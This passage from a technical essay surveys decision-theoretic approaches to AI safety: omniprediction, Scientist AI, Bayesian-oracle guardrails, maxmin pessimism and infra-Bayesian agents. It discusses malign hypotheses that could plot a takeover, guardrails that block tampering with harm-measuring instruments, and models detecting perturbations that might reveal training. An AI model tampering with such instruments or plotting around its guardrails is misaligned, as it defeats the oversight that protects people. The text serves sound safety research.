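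Full calibration is slow to achieve when the events follow no stable pattern. In *U-Calibration* (2023), Robert Kleinberg, Renato Paes Leme and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. Each decision-maker's utility from acting on a forecast defines a rule for scoring that forecast. The U-calibration error is the forecaster's worst regret under any bounded scoring rule of this kind, compared with the best constant forecast in hindsight. This error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, T, if and only if the regret of every decision-maker with bounded utility does too. Doing well under one scoring rule does not guarantee this for every decision-maker. Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm whose error grows only like the square root of T, even when an adversary chooses the events.

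This guarantee applies to every decision-maker, but it is weak. The dial model is perfectly calibrated, because it gives a break a probability of 0.01 every day and a break would happen on 1% of days. The machine's owner leaves it off and has zero regret, because no fixed action earns more than 0. But the owner earns 0.99 a day less than someone who listens for the rattle. The guarantee also takes longer to become useful when the stakes are high. Ignoring constant factors, the average regret after T days is at most the range of the utility function divided by the square root of T. For the machine, that is 501 divided by the square root of T, which falls below 1 only after about 250,000 days.

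*Omnipredictors* (2021), by Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues, introduced omniprediction, which uses a stronger standard of comparison. An omnipredictor is a single predictor defined relative to a class of decision rules and a family of loss functions. For each loss function in the family, the user can convert the predictions into actions with a simple formula and do almost as well as the best rule in the class for that loss. The predictor's designers don't need to know which loss function the user has.

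If the class contains the rule "start unless there is a rattle", the dial model is no longer good enough, since following that rule earns 0.99 a day. Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration is sufficient for omniprediction when the losses are convex and do not change too abruptly. A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated overall and within every group that the class can pick out. The dial model is not multicalibrated, because it gives a break a probability of 0.01 on days with a rattle, when a break is certain.

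A predictor can meet this standard without being close to the truth, as long as no rule in the class can exploit its errors. But the class still has to contain the right rule, and the model must be able to represent what that rule depends on. Rare events also make the standard slow to check, since collecting 100 days with a rattle takes about 10,000 days. The allowance in "almost as well" scales with the range of utility, so 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 5 for the machine, which is five times the most anyone can earn from it in a day.

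### World models inside general agents

If serving many goals requires accurate predictions, an agent that succeeds at many goals should contain them, even if nobody trained it to predict. Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, where it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that for every goal of up to n steps, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. The agent's choices alone are then enough to calculate approximate probabilities for what each action does in each state. The approximation improves as n grows and δ shrinks.

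The proof estimates the probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′ by giving the agent a choice between two goals. The agent will try a in s a total of n times, and before it starts, it must commit to one goal: that s′ follows at most k times, or that it follows more than k times. A perfect agent commits to whichever is more probable, so as k increases, its choice switches near k = p · n. With n = 100, the switch point gives p to within about 0.01. An agent that reaches only half the best possible probability of success may switch too early or too late, but for p = 0.5 this adds an error of only about 0.02.

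Like the theorem on causal models, this result concerns only the information in the agent's policy. It does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, which need not contain a world model. The assumption that the agent sees every state also excludes most practical settings.

The result explains when objective mismatch should matter less. A planner can balance a pole with a model that is wrong about almost everything else, but an agent needs a more broadly accurate model to succeed at a wide range of long tasks. However, the theorem does little to rule out errors about rare hazards. Suppose an agent operating a machine has to choose between the goals "no break in n starts" and "at least one break in n starts". If each start carries a 1% risk of a break, the first goal is more likely to be met for any n up to 68. An agent that knows the risk and one that considers the machine perfectly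 safe therefore make the same choice until n reaches 69. If the risk is one in 100,000, their choices first differ at more than 69,000 starts.

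## Keeping to prediction, or acting on many priors at once

An agent that acts on a single prior keeps the prior's mistakes wherever data cannot correct them. One way to depend less on the prior is to build a system that only predicts and leave the choices to people. Another is to keep several priors and choose the action whose worst-case result across those priors is best.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that keeps to prediction. Its world model generates hypotheses that explain the data, each consisting of statements about causes and effects, with a prior that favours short descriptions. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Since nobody can list all the hypotheses, both parts are neural networks that learn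 to approximate the calculation.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals, and to affect the world only through the probabilities it outputs. Its training objective depends on a fixed set of data, and it keeps no memory between questions. Given the prior and the data, each question has one correct answer, so an accurate system can't choose among answers based on their effects.

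A language model learns to predict what people write, including their lies and plans. Scientist AI instead treats a text as evidence that somebody wrote it. If a supplier writes that a machine is safe, Scientist AI treats "the machine is safe" as a separate statement that may or may not help explain why he wrote it.

A system like this needs no utility function and no exploration of its own. It still needs a prior that gives weight to the truth, and training has to find the hypotheses that matter. Bengio and colleagues admit that training can miss a good hypothesis. They suggest supplying all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that the system at least doesn't overlook those.

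The prior also determines which explanation the system favours when observations cannot distinguish between them. "The machine is safe" and "people in the trade believe that the machine is safe" may explain the same texts equally well. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues that the prior will usually favour the factual explanation, because one fact can explain what many different people write. It presents this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the system's answers stay consistent across paraphrases and contradictions.

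In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues also respond to Christiano's argument about malign hypotheses. They first argue that instructions for a hidden agent would lengthen a hypothesis and so reduce its prior weight. This doesn't address Christiano's version, in which the agents evolve from simple laws and need no such instructions. Their second, stronger reply is that the network has limited computing power, so any used to plot a takeover makes its predictions worse elsewhere. This works like a penalty on running time and has the same strengths and gaps as the speed prior. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that the threat needs more research.

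### A bound on the probability of harm

A predictor can serve as a guardrail that blocks another system's actions if they are too likely to cause harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) how a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm without knowing which hypothesis is true. Averaging the hypotheses' predictions may not be enough, because the true hypothesis may be one of a minority that predict harm.

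The guardrail uses a countable class of hypotheses, which is assumed to contain the true environment μ with a positive prior weight w(μ). Harm either happens or doesn't, and each hypothesis gives it a probability for each action. In the simplest case, where the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior settles on the truth. After enough data, the guardrail can then rely on a single cautious hypothesis, the one with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

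An agent's observations are rarely independent, so a second theorem drops that assumption. Its proof uses the fact that the expected value of 1/w(μ | x) never rises as data x come in. This means the probability that 1/w(μ | x) ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the truth, w(μ | x), never falls below δ · w(μ).

The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The combined weight is at most 1, so if α is below δ · w(μ), the truth stays among the kept hypotheses with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability that any kept hypothesis gives. Here is an example with an α of 0.05:

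| Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight needed to stay | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.049 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.050 | No |

The average probability of harm is 0.035, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 0.1 would allow this action if it used the average. The cautious guardrail uses the bound of 0.2 and blocks it. If α were 0.01, the fourth hypothesis would also stay and the bound would rise to 0.9.

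The lower the prior weight of the true hypothesis, the smaller α has to be. For a true hypothesis of 100 bits and a δ of 0.05, α must be below about 4 · 10⁻³². If the leading hypothesis has a posterior weight of one half, the guardrail may have to keep up to about 2 · 10³¹ hypotheses, and a single pessimistic one is enough to block an action.

In the two-dykes example, the truth has a posterior weight of 1/11, so the guardrail keeps it for any α up to 1/11. One of the kept hypotheses predicts a flood if the engineers reinforce the western dyke, and the other predicts a flood if they reinforce the eastern one, so the guardrail blocks both actions. It no longer treats the malign hypothesis as true, but it can't determine which dyke the engineers should reinforce.

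The method is more helpful when no observation can distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when an instrument records it. While the instrument works, observations don't change the odds between the two from their prior values. With a small enough α, both remain under consideration, so the guardrail can act on the first hypothesis even if the prior favours the second. If tampering with the instrument is a harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can try to block even the first attempt at tampering.

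Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward exceeds a limit. In each of 10,000 episodes per setting, the agent began with equal weights on 1,024 hypotheses and played for at most 25 steps. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that uses the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

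With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below 1/1,024. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The paper lists excessive caution first among its open problems and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

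The bound assumes an exact posterior, but a trained network only approximates one, and its errors might happen to serve some goal. The 2026 paper therefore requires "consequence-invariant" training, in which the effects of using a prediction never influence the training. Formally, swapping two futures with equal prior probability must leave training unchanged except that the two are swapped. Rewarding a predictor for bringing about one of them would violate this condition.

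Its main theorem caps the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor at C · R. R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the cap is one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. It is still an assumption that C is moderate. Consequence invariance does not prove this, but makes it plausible because it means that training does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

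The theorem also uses the posterior to measure danger, and the posterior may be wrong. In the dyke example, a predictor that reproduced the posterior exactly would count as safe, but the city would still flood. The paper acknowledges that the posterior may not reflect a hazard, and it assumes that nobody has skewed the prior or the data.

The paper specifies the requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero, the research organisation developing Scientist AI, also reports an experiment in which existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect and locate disturbances to their own internal activations. This result may bear on whether a model can recognise that it is in training, but the experiment does not test whether Scientist AI gives honest answers. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of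 computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

### When somebody acts on the predictions

One objection is that predictions are useful because people act on them, so a question-answering system affects the world through its users. A program can also query it for what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, and include the result in the next query, which makes the predictor part of an agent. The 2025 proposal describes both problems.

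Its proponents answer that a second copy of the predictor can check questions, answers and actions, and block those that are too risky. If a forecast might change the outcome, users can ask about a hypothetical world in which nobody sees the forecast. The proponents also call for laws and treaties to address deliberate misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor in a wider system of checks. For instance, if an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, while independent verification and operational controls provide further protection.

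But in the example of the machine that holds or breaks, a guardrail that blocks a start when the probability of a break exceeds 1/501 makes exactly the choice that maximises expected utility. An equally small error in its forecast can therefore lead to the same damaging mistake. The guardrail has to be accurate about every action anyone might propose, including untried ones, and an agent that searches for permitted actions will tend to find those whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Somebody also has to define harm and set the threshold.

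Separating the predictor from the agent has advantages. Treating harm as a yes-or-no event bounds the stakes, so a mugger cannot raise them by naming a larger number. People can also examine the forecast before anyone acts on it. However, a strange hypothesis can determine the answer to a hypothetical question about a very improbable situation, as it did in the brakes example. Bengio and colleagues propose refusing such questions. The 2026 safety argument does not cover agents built on top of the predictor.

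### Choosing the best worst case

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published axioms for an agent that keeps a set of priors instead of one. Their rule, maxmin expected utility, gives each action a the value

V(a) = the minimum, over all priors w in the set, of the expected utility of a under w,

and selects the action with the highest V. (The worst-case treatment of unassigned probability applies the same idea to the continuations that a semimeasure leaves open.)

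Suppose the engineers have two priors for the storm. After updating on the million readings, the probability that it strikes the east is 1/11 under the first prior and 0.8 under the second. Reinforcing the right dyke is still worth +1 and reinforcing the wrong one −1, but the engineers can now also evacuate the city, which is worth 0.2 wherever the storm strikes.

| Action | First prior | Second prior | Worst case |
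|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the eastern dyke | −0.82 | 0.60 | −0.82 |
| Reinforce the western dyke | 0.82 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Evacuate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rule selects evacuation, although each prior alone would lead to reinforcing a dyke. A single prior that gives the east a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 would produce the same choice. The set makes a difference in other choices. For example, an agent using the set will refuse an even-odds bet on the east and also refuse one on the west, whereas an agent with a single prior would always accept at least one of them.

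The agent no longer has to assign a probability to each prior, but someone has to choose the set of priors. Including every universal prior would not work, because for any policy, some universal prior is dogmatic about a different policy and gives the original policy a value arbitrarily close to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy would then have a worst-case value of zero, and the rule would give no reason to prefer one over another.

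### Pessimism with a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter build the set from a single prior in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). After each observation, their agent keeps its most probable hypotheses, taking them in order of posterior weight until their combined weight reaches β. With the four hypotheses in the earlier table and a β of 0.95, it would keep the first three. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case across the kept hypotheses. When that worst case is too poor compared with what it expects from a mentor, it lets the mentor act.

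If β is high enough, the agent is very unlikely to be the first to cause any event of a given kind, even if its designers never thought of that event. For an event that has never happened, the hypothesis class contains an environment that matches the true one until the event occurs and then gives no reward. This environment is like the imaginary hell in the dogmatic prior, but here it is useful. No data have counted against it, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it and avoids the event. The mentor can still cause the event, which gives the agent a precedent.

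Pessimism alone would stop the agent from learning about new actions, so the mentor does the exploring, as with Mentee. The guarantee is also similar. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to ask for help. But the prior must still give the true hypothesis positive weight, and the smaller that weight is, the closer β must be to 1. The mentor must also be competent and earn some reward. The agent is more cautious than one that averages over its hypotheses, but its prior still determines the ranking.

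### Plans that change on the way

Keeping many priors can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a pump has failed because exactly one of its parts, A, B or C, is broken. The probability that A is broken is 1/3. The agent has no idea how the other 2/3 divides between B and C, so it keeps one prior for each possible division. It can pack one spare part, A or B. If C is broken, it can repair the pump without a spare.

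Packing A works if A or C is broken, which has a probability between 1/3 and 1. Packing B works if B or C is broken, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. The agent plans to pack B because its worst case is better. It then phones and learns that C is intact. After it updates each prior by Bayes' rule, the probability that A is broken ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability that B is broken ranges from 0 to 2/3. The worst cases are now 1/3 for packing A and 0 for packing B, so it packs A.

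The agent could have foreseen this. If C had turned out to be broken, either spare would have done, so the call changes the outcome only by making the agent switch to A. Its guaranteed probability of success then falls from 2/3 to 1/3, so the agent would pay to avoid making a free phone call. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. It cannot happen to an agent that maximises expected utility under one prior and updates that prior by Bayes' rule.

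### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses a different update rule. The rule carries forward the utility an agent expected in the cases it has since ruled out, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

Let q be the prior probability that B is broken, so the prior probability that C is broken is 2/3 − q. Since the repair would have succeeded if C were broken, the agent adds 2/3 − q to the value of packing either spare. Packing A is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which could be as low as 1/3. Packing B is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 whatever q is, so the agent sticks to its plan and packs B. Oddly, its choice depends on what would have happened in a case it knows to be false.

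The theory's main purpose is to give guarantees when the true environment is not in the hypothesis class. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every action. The action's outcome may follow any distribution in the set, and the distribution may change each time in response to what the agent has done. A hypothesis is true if outcomes always follow distributions in its sets. It can therefore be true without describing the environment completely, and several hypotheses can be true at once. For example, a household robot's hypothesis could give precise probabilities for how objects move, but only a range of probabilities for what people do.

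This would help the system with room for only one connection, which learned to predict a lamp because that reduced its log loss most. A hypothesis of the new kind could specify that the machine rattles on 1% of mornings and breaks on at most 0.1% of the others. It could leave the lamp's behaviour unspecified, so the lamp's unpredictability would no longer count against it. Starting the machine only on quiet mornings is then worth at least 0.99 · (1 − 501 · 0.001), or about 0.49 a day.

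Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the reward that the best policy under a true hypothesis is guaranteed to get. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis in its class does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or better. For tasks with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove that total regret grows at most like

H · √(S³AT),

up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound by other researchers was H² times the cube root of SAT². To cut the average regret per episode to a tenth, an agent needs 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. But if there are 100 states, two actions and ten steps per episode, the new bound becomes the smaller one only after about 200 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether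 an efficient one can achieve regret that grows like √T.

The class must still contain a true hypothesis that guarantees a worthwhile reward. The reward has to be bounded and depend only on the agent's actions and observations, so a false cure earns as much as a real one if those are the same. Traps also remain a problem. If one mistake could permanently disable the agent, every true hypothesis would have to allow for the disabled state in every episode, which would reduce the guaranteed reward to whatever a disabled agent can get.

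Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with few outcomes and no changing state. In one test, the first arm of a bandit gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every step. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and it would not switch even if the first arm kept giving more reward. They compare it with Bayesian agents that are certain of one extreme case, and acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have made the same choice.

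A second test better shows how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent must learn which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table shows the Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

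| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent and equal to the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times. Once the infra-Bayesian agent has learned which arm gives the higher reward, it avoids that arm, because in a risky world that arm has the trap.

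Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the Bayesian agent's prior is to be badly wrong. The infra-Bayesian agent cannot calculate that likelihood because it assigns no weights to the two kinds of world, so its designers have to judge it before choosing which agent to build.
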